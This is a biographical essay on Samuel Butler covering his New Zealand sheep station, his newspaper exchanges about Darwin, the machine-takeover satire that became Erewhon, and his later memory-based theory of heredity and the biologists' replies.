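# Samuel Butler (1835–1902): sheep farmer, painter and author of Erewhon

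## How did a clergyman's son come to farm sheep in New Zealand?

Samuel Butler was an English novelist and satirist who also painted, composed music and argued about biology. People still read him mainly for *Erewhon* (1872), a satire set in an imaginary country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines, and *The Way of All Flesh* (1903), a novel about a clerical family published the year after his death. Robinson (1990), in *Butler, Samuel*, ranks *Erewhon* with *Gulliver's Travels* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and traces its setting and much of its thought to the four and a half years Butler spent in New Zealand as a young man.

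### Family, Cambridge and the refusal of ordination

Butler's father and grandfather were both Church of England clergymen. His grandfather, also named Samuel, was headmaster of Shrewsbury School and later Bishop of Lichfield. His father, Thomas, taught under him at Shrewsbury before becoming rector of Langar in Nottinghamshire, and Butler grew up in the rectory there. Butler also had two early enthusiasms unconnected with the Church, Italy and the music of Handel. His parents took him to Italy when he was eight, and he first heard Handel's music at school. According to *Samuel Butler*, by his friend and biographer Jones (1913), neither was ever far from his mind again.

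Butler attended Shrewsbury School from 1848 to 1854 and then St John's College, Cambridge, where he steered the college boat and showed no strong leaning towards any one subject. He planned to take his degree in mathematics and returned to classics only in his last year. He still earned a first in the 1858 Classical Tripos, the honours examination in Greek and Latin, and placed twelfth.

Butler also found his first readers at Cambridge. The Simeonites, evangelical undergraduates named after the preacher Charles Simeon, dropped religious tracts into other men's letter boxes at night. Bartholomew (1913), in *Samuel Butler and the Simeonites*, describes three anonymous printed pieces that he found among a Cambridge collector's papers. One is a real tract and two are parodies, and someone has written "By S. Butler. March 31" at the top of the second parody. The year was 1855, when Butler was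 nineteen. Three years later some members of St John's started a magazine, *The Eagle*, and its first issue included his article on English composition, later reprinted in Butler's *Cambridge Pieces* (1914). He advised writers to be clear about their meaning first and then to fuss as little as possible over how to put it. He signed the article "Cellarius", a Latin form of "Butler" and a pen name he used again in New Zealand.

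Everyone assumed that he would become a clergyman. After his degree he moved to London to prepare for ordination in the Church of England, and he lived and worked among the poor as lay assistant to Philip Perring, the curate of St James's, Piccadilly. Jones says that Butler first faced theological questions through this work and felt bound to think them out for himself. In the Church's baptism service the priest declares the child regenerate, meaning spiritually reborn, although an infant is far too young to believe anything. Butler concluded that he could not believe the rite had any such effect. As a parish clergyman he would have had to perform it and vouch for what it did, so he declined ordination.

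Butler recalled, in a passage Jones quotes, that he "had got as far as disbelief in infant baptism, but no further". An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *BUTLER, Samuel* (1966) attributes his refusal to an inability to take the Church's teaching seriously, but that sounds more like the Butler of later years.

Butler now wanted to be a painter, but his father, who had the money, disapproved. Butler returned to Cambridge to look for pupils and perhaps a college fellowship, but pupils were few and the fellowship looked unlikely. In a long correspondence, he and his father considered farming in England, tutoring, homoeopathic medicine, publishing, the army, the bar, diplomacy and, again, art, before settling on emigration. Only a month before he sailed, Butler still preferred western Canada to New Zealand, as Robinson notes, so farming sheep there was not a long-held plan. In an October 1865 letter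 to Charles Darwin, printed in *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue* (Jones, 1912), Butler explained that he had wanted for years to pursue art and had gone to New Zealand because his father objected to it so strongly.

Butler had booked a berth in the *Burmah*. Her owners then altered the ship to make room for livestock, a cousin passed on some information about her, and Butler very reluctantly took back his passage money and changed to the *Roman Emperor*, which left Gravesend on 1 October 1859. On his first night aboard he did not say his prayers, for the first time in his life, and he never resumed them. He spent the voyage reading Gibbon and a textbook of agricultural chemistry, learning the concertina and running a choir. When the ship reached Lyttelton, the pilot told the captain that the *Burmah* had not come in, and she was never heard of again.

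### What a sheep run cost

Butler landed on 27 January 1860 at Lyttelton, the port of Canterbury, a South Island province that English colonists had been settling since 1850. The chief town, Christchurch, lay over the hill. Butler had money from his father but did not know what to do with it. He worked through the choices in his letters home, which his family later published as *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement* (1863, reprinted 1914).

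The simplest way to invest in sheep was to put them out "on terms". An investor bought young ewes at 25s. each and handed them to a farmer with grass to spare. The farmer kept the wool and in return paid the investor 2s. 6d. a head each year, a return of 10 per cent. The investor also received an agreed share of the lambs. Butler drew up a schedule for 500 ewes costing £625. After seven years, the flock would number 2,582 and have brought in £1,067 10s. in wool money. He then lowered his estimate by counting the 700 oldest sheep as worthless, valuing the other 1,800 or so at only 10s. each, and allowing himself to spend a tenth of his outlay every year. That still left £900 in sheep and £630 in savings, nearly two and a half times what he had put in.

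A man could expect to earn more with a run of his own. A run, or station, was a large tract of grazing land that he rented from the government. The rent was a farthing an acre for each of the first two years, a halfpenny in the third and three farthings from then on, on terms due to lapse in 1870. Anyone could buy most of the land at £2 an acre, a price high enough to keep buyers off poor hill country. Sheep farmers sold each other the "goodwill" of a run, the right to go on occupying it, which in early 1860 cost about £100 per 1,000 acres. Butler reckoned on £2,000 for a run of 20,000 acres, £2,500 for 2,000 ewes, and £1,500 for buildings, bullocks, stores and the lean first two years. For this total of £6,000, a man could expect an income of about £2,000 a year once the flock had grown to 10,000. The chief danger was scab, a skin disease that one infected sheep could give to a whole flock.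 The owner then had to dip every animal in hot tobacco water, including his neighbour's sheep if the flocks had mixed.

By the time Butler arrived, other men held all the known sheep country. He could buy somebody out at £100 per 1,000 acres, or find unclaimed land and take it up for about £1 per 1,000. For the 5,000 acres with which he began, that meant £500 or £5. The £1 appears to be the first year's rent, since 1,000 acres at a farthing an acre come to £1 0s. 10d. A man who bought the goodwill owed rent as well, so an explorer saved the full £500. Even at the full rate of three farthings an acre, rent on 5,000 acres would be only £15 12s. 6d. a year. According to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand, Butler was also unsure how far his father would go on paying, which gave him another reason to look for unclaimed land. However, most of the land still unclaimed in 1860 had some drawback.

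### Mesopotamia

He bought a horse for £55 and between late February and May searched the upper valleys of four rivers. On the first trip, up a branch of the Rakaia, he and a companion turned back below a snowy pass once they were sure that no grass lay beyond it. Alone on the Waimakariri, he saw a low, wooded gap that he believed would lead to the west coast, but he left it because he did not want to attempt it without help. Robinson thinks that only the lack of a companion kept him from being the first European to reach Arthur's Pass. In April he and a partner tried the Rangitata and followed a tributary, Forest Creek, into the hills. From a peak at its head he suddenly saw Mount Cook. He described the view at length, then reminded himself that "a mountain here is only beautiful if it has good grass on it".

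There was some grass nearby, and on 16 April 1860 he applied for 5,000 acres. He sensibly spent the winter there before putting sheep on the land, living in a V hut, a thatched roof set straight on the ground with no walls, some twenty-five miles from the next human habitation. He learned that the land was too snowy to use by itself and would be profitable only together with lower country that stayed clear. He had added another 5,000 acres in May, and in September he bought out the holders of an adjoining run, so only part of the station came from his own exploring. He named it Mesopotamia, Greek for "between rivers", because rivers cut it off from everywhere else, as Foster explains in the same 1966 encyclopaedia.

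J. H. Caton, who had a claim in the same block, had built a hut on the best site for a homestead before the survey fixed the boundaries, and the ground turned out to be Butler's. Caton refused compensation, so Butler decided to buy the freehold of the twenty acres round the hut for £40. Caton decided to do the same. Both had to apply to the Land Office in Christchurch, nearly a hundred miles away, where the commissioners heard applicants in the order their names were listed in a book.

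Early on a Wednesday, Butler looked round and saw Caton riding a quarter of a mile behind him. They rode on together for some miles, each knowing what the other was doing but neither mentioning it. Butler's horse gave out sixty miles short of town, so he borrowed a fresh one at a station, forded the Rakaia a few hours before it flooded, and reached Christchurch by seven the next morning. The office was due to open at ten, but at twenty to ten he found the doors open and Caton's name in the book on the table, written about half an hour earlier. Directly underneath was Butler's own name, which his solicitor had entered the day before on other business. Caton could not honestly have signed that morning above an entry from the previous day. The commissioners let Butler buy, and a few weeks later he paid Caton for the hut and yard. All this is Butler's version, in which Caton appears only as "G-".

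Mesopotamia grew to some 55,000 acres, eleven times the first claim, and seven men worked on it. Butler built a cottage of sods and cob and had a piano brought up by bullock dray. He later told Darwin that he had "worked like a common servant, though on a run of my own", which may well be true of the first two years. He had a partner from March 1862 and a manager soon after, so he could spend long stretches in Christchurch. There he played at concerts, examined schoolboys and wrote for *The Press*, the town's new newspaper.

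Early in 1861 Butler and John Holland Baker went looking for more country above the Rangitata. From a saddle now named after Butler, they saw a gap in the main range beyond the Rakaia, and on 3 February they reached the gap, Whitcombe Pass. Robinson credits Butler with discovering and crossing it; An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand adds that the two men did not go down the western side, so they crossed only the top of the pass. As a result of the trip, Butler took up more land along the Rakaia, and ten years later the climb became the hero's route "over the range" into Erewhon.

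### The book he disowned

*A First Year in Canterbury Settlement* came out in London under Butler's name in 1863. His father had compiled it from Butler's letters home, a journal and some articles that Butler had sent to *The Eagle*, again as "Cellarius". The book is an odd mixture of travel diary and handbook, with a plan for a sheepyard and a warning against boiling flannel shirts. In its note *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement (1863)*, St John's College, Cambridge, ranks the book among the most valuable and vivid accounts of life on an early New Zealand station.

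Butler could not stand the book. In 1889 he told a friend that he had never written freely to his family, that they had cut whatever was at all free, and that when he looked into the printed copy he had seen "prig" written on the pages and read no further. R. A. Streatfeild, his literary executor, found evidence that supports his complaint about the cuts. While editing the 1914 reprint, he compared the book with the magazine articles and found that somebody had toned down passages, apparently to remove their youthful cocksureness. But Streatfeild also advised caution about Butler's account. According to the father's preface, Butler consented to the printing, and the text was sent to New Zealand for him to revise. On the way back it sank with the mail ship, and salvagers recovered it barely legible. Robinson puts most weight on the father's part, and thinks that Butler almost certainly wrote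 the savage review in *The Press* that October. The reviewer claims to have no idea who Mr. Butler is and advises him to keep his first impressions in manuscript.

### Why he left

In May 1864 Butler sold Mesopotamia to William Parkerson. He came away with about £8,000, roughly double what he had started with four years earlier, which is a return of about 19 per cent a year. If he had lent £4,000 to a Christchurch merchant at the going rate of 10 per cent, he would have had about £5,860. Good management explains part of the difference, and a rising market must explain some of the rest, since between early 1860 and August 1862 the price of ewes rose from 25s. to 30s. and the goodwill of runs also became more expensive. He left the money in the colony on mortgage, also at 10 per cent, and lived on the interest until he lost most of the capital in bad investments in the 1870s.

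Butler told Darwin he had sold the station because he thought prices were about to fall, "which they have since done". In a note of August 1862 he had already attributed the high price of sheep to the gold diggings in Otago, the province to the south, and predicted that it must drop before long if the diggings failed. He told Darwin that, with the station gone and no other plan, he took the chance to go back to painting.

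Biographers have looked for a more personal reason for his departure, because he left so suddenly that it damaged several friendships. The usual explanation is his attachment to Charles Paine Pauli, a lawyer whom he supported until Pauli's death in 1897. Robinson suspects that a refusal from Mary Brittan, to whom Butler was rumoured to have proposed that year, may have mattered more. Butler sailed for home with Pauli on 15 June 1864, via Callao in Peru, and was in London by August.

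## What did he write about Darwin and machines, and did he mean it?

Butler was on his way to New Zealand when Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in the autumn of 1859, and he read it there a year or so later. He told Darwin afterwards that he knew nothing of natural history and had loved the book for the questions it suggested. Over the next ten years he responded to it with a dialogue, a newspaper quarrel, three articles about machines and a novel.

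### Cats, quail and a barrel organ

The dialogue appeared unsigned in *The Press* on 20 December 1862. R. A. Streatfeild reprinted it, with the letters that followed, in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). The dialogue explains natural selection in terms that a sheep farmer would recognise. One speaker, C., has gathered from the *Origin* only that men come from monkeys, monkeys from something else, and so on down to duckweed. The other, F., takes him through the theory step by step.

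F. argues that animals multiply until something checks them. Quail had been plentiful in Canterbury because they had enough to eat and could hide from hawks. Then settlers brought cats, and the tussock grass gave the quail little protection from them. The cats multiplied because they had plenty of food and no natural enemy. Once they had eaten the larks too, they would have little left but the occasional dead lamb, and famine would kill the weaker, slower and less cunning cats. The rest would breed, and cats would gradually improve, as a flock does when the farmer culls it. F. adds that young animals differ slightly from their parents and can sometimes pass the difference on. He thinks this is enough, over hundreds of millions of years, to produce every living species from a few simple forms.

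C. objects that if there was no fall of man, there can be no redemption. F. replies, "I believe in Christianity, and I believe in Darwin", and says the two must be reconcilable because both are true. Butler himself probably did not hold this position. He had given up prayer in 1859, and before he left the colony he began a pamphlet arguing that Christ did not die on the cross.

*The Press* answered on 17 January 1863 with a leading article called *Barrel-Organs*. Its unnamed writer compared human invention to a barrel organ, which can play only a fixed set of tunes. He called Darwin's theory an old tune that Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, the Scottish judge Lord Monboddo and the philosopher Giordano Bruno had already played. Butler believed the writer was Charles Abraham, Bishop of Wellington, though Streatfeild did not know what Butler based this on.

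Butler replied on 21 February under the initials "A.M.", and to keep up the disguise he began by attacking his own dialogue. He called its author rash, "evidently well satisfied with himself, very possibly mistaken". He then restated the leading article as a string of non sequiturs, including that Darwin is wrong because the Inquisition burnt Bruno, who was a pantheist. Butler told Darwin in 1865 that he had written as someone else because two or three people whose opinion he valued had criticised the dialogue severely in his hearing. He added that he had kept his tone moderate, though he "was really exceedingly angry".

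Butler, writing as A.M., asked whether Erasmus Darwin had ever written anything bearing on natural selection. His opponent, now signing himself "The Savoyard", found a passage in which Erasmus supposed that the first insects were parts of flowers that had broken loose and slowly acquired wings, fins or claws through their efforts to feed and protect themselves. Butler conceded the point, but asked how the discovery of the egg could "invalidate the excellence of the chicken". Later in life he changed his mind about the merits of the older evolutionists.

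The two men also quarrelled about a passage on bears in the *Origin*. The leading article had mocked Darwin for supposing that bears could catch flies in the water until they grew fins. A.M. called this disgraceful, because his copy mentioned only a black bear seen swimming with its mouth open, catching insects. The Savoyard then quoted an earlier edition, in which Darwin saw no difficulty in natural selection turning a race of bears into something "as monstrous as a whale". The editor of *The Press* concluded that Darwin had withdrawn the passage.

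Meanwhile a copy of the dialogue had reached Darwin. He sent the newspaper to an English magazine with a note, *To an editor*, dated 24 March and almost certainly written in 1863, on the "very improbable chance" that the magazine had room for a reprint. Nobody has identified the magazine. Darwin did not know who had written the dialogue, but he admired its spirit and accuracy and was surprised that it came from a colony only twelve years old. The dialogue was then forgotten until 1912, when Jones bought Darwin's note from a London dealer for 27s. 6d. and wrote to *The Press*, which reprinted the dialogue that June.

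Butler and Darwin first exchanged letters in 1865, when Butler sent Darwin his finished pamphlet on the Resurrection, along with A.M.'s letter. Darwin enjoyed the part in which Butler criticised himself, but did not mention that he had once tried to get the dialogue reprinted. He suggested that Butler might write a book about a colonist's life in New Zealand, evidently unaware that one had appeared under Butler's name two years earlier.

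### Two views of a machine

On 13 June 1863, nine days before A.M.'s last letter, *The Press* printed another letter by Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines*, this time signed "Cellarius". It begins by comparing the lever, the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Plants and animals had changed very little in the time machines took to develop that far. Cellarius therefore proposes that machines are a new kingdom of life, which has followed the animals as animals followed plants and plants followed minerals.

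If so, a naturalist ought to be able to classify them into genera and species and trace their descent. Cellarius says he is not learned enough to do this, but he offers some hints. Early vertebrates were often bigger than their living descendants, and machines also tend to shrink as they improve. The watch developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks may one day die out as the saurians did, leaving only watches. Machines also have rudimentary organs, which are useless remnants of once-useful parts. The small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, for example, was originally a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table.

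Cellarius then asks what kind of creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argues that people keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and that this self-regulation will do for machines what intellect did for humanity. The machines will have no evil passions, and people will come to look up to them. Man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He may well be better off, since the machines will need him to feed and repair them and to help them produce their young, and people generally treat useful animals kindly. Cellarius, a sheep farmer, counts sheep among these animals and has no doubt that meat-eating has made the lower animals happier.

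Butler admits that machines cannot yet breed by themselves, although machinery already makes machinery. But he says that more people spend their lives tending or improving them every day, so he thinks their supremacy is only a matter of time. He ends by calling for war to the death, with every machine destroyed at once. If anyone replies that this is impossible, he says, that proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

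The analogy is weakest on its most important point, selection. In nature, creatures survive if they can look after themselves, but Cellarius concedes that machines are selected for their usefulness to man. There is no obvious reason why a process that favours the best servants should end by producing masters. His only answer is that the more useful machines become, the less people can do without them. That is a real argument, but it hardly justifies destroying every machine. He also treats the main objection as further proof, which makes his case impossible to refute and looks like part of the joke.

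Butler wrote the next article in London and sent it to *The Press*, which printed it on 29 July 1865. *Lucubratio Ebria*, roughly "a drunken night's study", opens with the narrator taking a late glass of hot whisky and water. The narrator says it is a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, and treat machines as living things that will triumph over mankind. The narrator instead describes machines as extra limbs. An ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and man went on adding limbs until he became a "vertebrate machinate mammal". His umbrella is an organ that he puts out in wet weather, he keeps his memory in a pocket-book, and a railway train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people can own at once.

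Limbs of this kind cost money, so the narrator concludes that the main varieties of the human race are the rich and the poor, who differ far more in physical organisation than any two of the so-called human types. A rich man can go to England when he likes, but a poor man's legs will not take him there. By this reckoning, the Rothschild banking family are the most astonishing organisms in the world.

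Four weeks earlier, on 1 July, a London paper called the *Reasoner* had printed *The Mechanical Creation*, an enlarged version of the 1863 letter. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, Butler wrote this version after *Lucubratio Ebria*, although it came out first. If that is right, he improved the case for machines as rivals soon after rejecting the idea.

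### How the articles became *Erewhon*

Butler spent most of the next five years painting. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he recalled that before 1870 he had written only four of the papers that later went into *Erewhon*. One was about machines, and the others were about a world of unborn souls, the "Musical Banks", and the trial of a man for having consumption. In the autumn of 1870 Frederick Napier Broome, a friend from New Zealand, suggested that he add to his articles and string them together into a book. Butler worked on it in the evenings and on Sundays. He sent the manuscript in pieces to Eliza Savage, whom he had met at art school, and later gave her the first copy, inscribed with thanks for "many invaluable suggestions and corrections". Jones knew of the inscription from a bookseller's catalogue.

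He took the manuscript to the publishers Chapman and Hall on 1 May 1871. They refused it on the advice of their reader, the novelist George Meredith, who thought it a philosophical work that few people would want. Butler later said that he would have given the same advice. Early in 1872 he took it to Trübner, who published it anonymously at the end of March, at Butler's expense.

The hero, a young man looking for sheep country, crosses a mountain range and comes down into Erewhon, whose name is "nowhere" spelt more or less backwards. Officials take away his watch and put him in prison. He learns that the Erewhonians put people on trial for being ill and regard fraud as an illness, which a "straightener" treats. They also make a show of using the Musical Banks, which are Butler's version of the Church and issue money that buys nothing. He falls in love with Arowhena, his host's younger daughter,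 and they escape together by balloon.

By Butler's account, the first edition of *Erewhon* sold out in about three weeks, helped by good early reviews in the *Pall Mall Gazette* and the *Spectator*. Many readers took the book for a sequel to *The Coming Race* (1871), Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel about a superior people living underground. Butler denied any debt to that novel in his *Preface to Second Edition*, dated 9 June 1872. He wrote that he had finished all but the last twenty pages of his book before he saw *The Coming Race* advertised, and that he had avoided reading it until his own proofs were done.

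The *Athenaeum* named him as the author on 25 May. According to Jones, weekly sales then fell from fifty to two or three. Butler remembered this when he published his next book under a false name. Readers' disappointment that the author was not famous may explain most of the fall, but the first printing had also run out by the end of May, and the second edition did not appear until July.

### The argument inside the novel

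The hero learns why Erewhon has no advanced machines from an old treatise, which he translates over three chapters, breaking off wherever he can't follow the argument. The first chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, begins with consciousness. Anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have wrongly denied that consciousness could ever arise there, so it would be rash to say now that no new kind of mind can appear. Machines have little consciousness at present, but so do molluscs, and machines are changing much faster. If conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and machines have come so far in the last thousand, what may machines become in another twenty million?

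No one can say where consciousness starts. A fly-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. If the potato has some consciousness, the higher machines probably have a little too. If it has none and evolution is true, human beings come from ancestors with no consciousness at all, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

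That second possibility seems to require machines that breed. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the treatise's answer is that machines already produce nearly all other machines. Many plants need bees to reproduce, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet the plants and the colony both have reproductive systems. A complicated machine is more like "a city or society" than a single animal, so nobody should expect one steam engine to give birth to another.

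The last chapter, *The Machines*, answers the objection that an engine has no will of its own by denying that people have one either. It argues that a man's actions depend entirely on his constitution and on the forces acting on him, and that he seems unpredictable only because nobody knows them all. An engine driver can stop his train when he pleases, but what he pleases depends on employers who supply him with food and warmth, and his engine needs much the same. Machines cope badly with emergencies, but an oyster can deal only with those it is likely to meet, and steam engines already oil themselves and control their own speed.

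The writer says he fears none of the existing machines, only how fast they are changing. He does not expect a battle. He argues that steam has allowed the population to grow so much that suddenly taking it away would be like doubling the number of people without any more food. Most people will accept whatever gives them cheaper food and clothing, so "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches".

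He also reports the case for giving in to the machines. They would need people, so they would look after them, and it would be foolish to refuse a benefit merely because somebody else gains more. His only reply is that he cannot bear to think of his descendants as inferior to anything, just as he could not bear to believe that his remotest ancestors were anything but human. He has argued from evolution all along, but at the decisive point Butler gives him the feelings of Darwin's opponents instead of a reason.

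One other Erewhonian answered the treatise. His reply restates the argument of *Lucubratio Ebria*, repeating whole phrases, that machines are detached limbs and man is a "machinate mammal". The one danger he sees is that machines will make the strong and the weak so nearly equal that bodies degenerate, until a man is nothing but "soul and mechanism". The Erewhonians found the first writer more convincing. He had asked them to destroy the inventions of the last three hundred years, and they settled on 271 years after long wrangling over a washerwoman's mangle, which they finally ruled dangerous. Civil war followed and nearly ruined the country.

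### How serious was he?

Some reviewers thought that the machine chapters made fun of Darwin's theory. Butler was upset, and in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he called the idea that machines will supplant people an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first worked out "for mere fun". He wrote that he had used it in *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. He had in mind *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, a bishop and no relation, who defended Christian doctrine by pointing to equally puzzling things in the ordinary course of nature. Samuel Butler had not revealed this in *Erewhon* because the book already contained as much heresy as it could carry, because an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and because the chapters were funnier without one. In the preface to the second edition, he repeated that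 he never meant to laugh at Darwin and hinted at a book guilty of "the specious misuse of analogy", but did not name it.

This explanation fits the chapters well. Like the bishop, the Erewhonian writer repeatedly argues that since one unlikely thing has happened in nature, another may. But it explains only the novel, because by Butler's account he had already developed the idea for amusement before he aimed it at the *Analogy*. He was also apologising to a man he admired, so he had reason to make the theory sound sillier than he thought it was.

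Darwin, who had sent for *Erewhon* himself, accepted the explanation and invited Butler to Down, his house in Kent. Butler went on 19 May with the sculptor Thomas Woolner and his wife. He also passed on some drawings of dogs by eighteen-year-old Arthur May, and Darwin paid two guineas for them and used them in *The Expression of the Emotions* (1872). In his letter of 30 May, Butler thanked the Darwins for the visit and promised a copy of the second edition of *Erewhon*, whose preface would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". He later visited again and became friendly with Darwin's son Francis.

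The best evidence that Butler meant more than "mere fun" is that he kept returning to the subject, in 1863, twice in 1865, and again for the novel. *Babbage Meets Darwin* infers from this that the Erewhonian writers speak for Butler. That is hard to accept, because those writers contradict each other, as his two articles in *The Press* had done. He liked arguing both sides under different names. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler's technique, called him "a master of the oblique".

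He probably never expected machines to take over, but he did want to know where a living body ends and a tool begins. The preface of 1901 supports this, because in it he says that the view of machines in his second article led him to the theory of *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still believes "to be quite sound". He does not endorse the idea of a takeover in the same way.

Later readers have mostly been interested in the idea that machines might take over. George Eliot imagined machines that repair and reproduce themselves in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), and Butler thought she had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*, though the idea was common enough by then for her to have reached it alone. In about 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred to *Erewhon* for how it might happen. *The Book of Machines*,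 a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, reprints the chapters and expresses amazement that such ideas were published within fifteen years of the *Origin*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* traces present-day ideas about superintelligence (machines more intelligent than people) back at least as far as the 1863 letter. The American botanist Asa Gray had already compared inventions with species in 1860, using boats to explain natural selection, but Butler went on to ask what would become of the people who built the machines.

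## Why did an admirer of Darwin become his opponent?

Butler turned against Darwin's theory before he quarrelled with Darwin. *Life and Habit*, the first of his four books on evolution, came out in December 1877, though it was dated 1878, and the quarrel began two years later. He never doubted that species had evolved, but he came to deny that natural selection was the main cause. He thought that living things had shaped themselves through their wants and efforts. On this view, the purpose in nature came from the creatures themselves rather than from a designer.

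### The chicken that had done it before

The theory grew out of his 1865 article on machines as extra limbs. If machines are limbs that people make outside their bodies, then a creature's own limbs might be machines that it makes inside its body. A toolmaker knows what he wants a tool for and gets better at making it with practice, so Butler had to explain who made a chicken's beak and when the maker had practised.

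Butler's argument began with habit. A beginner at the piano thinks about every note, but a practised player can get through a difficult piece with hardly any attention. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, summarised the rest of the argument in *Organisation and Intelligence* (1879), a review for the journal *Nature*. People are most conscious of speech, reading and writing, which only human beings have acquired. They are less conscious of eating, breathing and seeing, which they owe to ancestors who were not yet human, and least conscious of digestion and circulation, which go back to invertebrates. Butler concluded that bodily functions are habits too, and that the oldest need the least thought because they are the most practised.

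He applied this to a chicken in the egg, which grows legs that it will run on as soon as it hatches and a horny tip to its bill for breaking the shell. This is skilled work, and in Butler's experience people become skilled only by doing a thing many times. The chicken has never hatched before, so he reasoned that its ancestors must have done the practising in their own eggs. But one person's piano practice does not improve another's playing, so Butler concluded that ancestor and descendant must be one individual: "it is the same chicken which makes itself over and over again".

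To make this less strange, Butler asked what makes anyone the same individual over time. We consider a man of eighty the same person as the baby he once was, though the two have little in common in body or mind. The baby was once a fertilised egg, and the egg came from its parents' bodies. Butler could find no point where one being stops and another begins, so he treated parents and offspring as a single long life, and instinct as that life's memory of what it had done before.

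On Butler's theory, the chicken is not aware of remembering because long practice makes remembering unconscious. He observed that a man always puts the same leg into his trousers first, yet cannot say which leg until he puts them on. In the same way, conditions inside the egg remind the chicken of each step as it comes. Butler explained old age by the same principle. He argued that a child can inherit its parents' memories only up to its conception, so once it passes the age they were then, its body has no experience to follow and begins to blunder. He ended by defining life as "that property of matter whereby it can remember".

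The argument fails at the claim that skill comes only from practice. That is true of pianists, but natural selection can produce skill without practice. If chicks with soft bills die in the shell, while those with harder bills get out and breed, later chicks will have hard bills that no chick ever learned to make. Butler needed to rule this out, and he could not do so by describing how people learn the piano.

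### From memory to design

Ewald Hering, a physiologist in Prague, had proposed a similar theory in an 1870 lecture. Turbil (2017), in *Making Heredity Matter*, explains that Hering stretched "memory" beyond deliberate recollection to cover reflexes, instincts and the way living matter reproduces itself. Butler heard of this on 26 September 1877, when Darwin's son Francis visited him while Butler was still writing *Life and Habit*. Butler seems to have reached the idea independently, since he had thirty pages of notes for the book by February 1876. In June 1874, on a hill above Montreal, he had drafted a passage comparing the voices of a man's forefathers to the church bells he could hear from the city.

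In *Life and Habit* Butler still called his theory "a valuable adjunct to Darwinism". But memory cannot explain how a creature first came to do something, and on that point he sided with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lamarck had argued in 1809 that new surroundings give an animal new needs and therefore new habits. He thought that the parts it used more would develop, the parts it stopped using would dwindle, and its offspring would inherit the changes. Natural selection preserves useful differences but does not produce them, and Butler disliked leaving their origin to luck. According to St John's College, Cambridge, in *'Unconscious Memory', by Samuel Butler (1880)*, he could not accept "a world of chance and blindness".

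Butler made the disagreement public in *Evolution, Old and New* (1879). He described at length the theories of three earlier evolutionists, Lamarck, the Comte de Buffon and Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, and judged these theories better than Darwin's. He also added to his own theory the claim that the memory behind heredity must be "a mindful and designing memory". In *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he translated Hering's lecture and went beyond it, suggesting that every atom can feel and remember a little. Hering had traced memory to vibrations in living matter. Butler was inclined to agree but asserted only that whatever explains memory must also explain heredity.

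In *Luck, or Cunning?* (1886), Butler insisted that heredity and memory are substantially the same and that organic development involves design. He also tried to show that leading biologists already taught his view without admitting it. He had made the same complaint two years earlier about George Romanes, a naturalist and ally of Darwin.

Butler and Darwin were closer on inheritance than all this suggests. Darwin's granddaughter Nora Barlow, in her edition of *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), notes that he relied more and more on the inheritance of acquired characters in later editions of the *Origin*. In 1868 he proposed a mechanism for it, in which each part of the body gives off minute particles called gemmules, which reach the offspring through the reproductive organs. So both men believed that a creature could pass on some effects of its own activity. They disagreed about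 whether this or natural selection contributed more to evolution, and about whether mind played any part.

### What the biologists made of it

Wallace called *Life and Habit* more amusing than most novels and thought it might one day provide a clue to some deep mysteries of life. He also thought that Butler's theory and Darwin's could be combined, and that Butler failed to see this because he had no practical knowledge of natural history. Butler printed that criticism at the front of *Evolution, Old and New*, apparently believing that the book refuted it. Wallace disagreed in *Butler's "Evolution, Old and New"* (1879).

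Butler complained that natural selection depended on luck, because he thought it required one animal in a litter to be born fitter than the rest. Wallace had a good answer. In any species, he replied, half the individuals are above the middle in any given respect, so half of all foxes are faster than the other half. If conditions change so that speed matters more, nearly all the survivors each year will come from the faster half, and the species will improve steadily without any rare accident. Wallace was less convincing on where the differences come from. He thought they needed no explanation, because no two complicated bodies could be identical, but this does not explain why offspring inherit some differences and not others.

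Wallace also asked for evidence that wanting a change produces one. Sheep in tropical Queensland ought to want less wool, yet the colony produced as much wool per person as the rest of Australia. Pigeon fanciers had bred fantails and pouters by selection, but no breeder had found a use for Lamarck's principle. Butler had chosen the wingless beetles of Madeira as a test case. He supposed that beetles had stopped flying when the wind threatened to carry them out to sea, and had gradually lost their wings through disuse. Wallace answered that insects don't know about the danger and fly to their deaths in huge numbers every year.

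In his review of Butler's *Unconscious Memory*, Romanes (1881) raised the most serious difficulty. Practice may alter an animal's brain, but the animal passes on a reproductive cell, which is nothing like a brain. Romanes asked how the alteration gets from one to the other, and said that calling heredity "memory" does not explain it. Unfortunately, he also insulted Butler, calling him an "upstart ignoramus" and advising him to go back to painting or, if the painters would not have him, to try the homoeopaths. Darwin thanked Romanes warmly in private and called the review "heroic".

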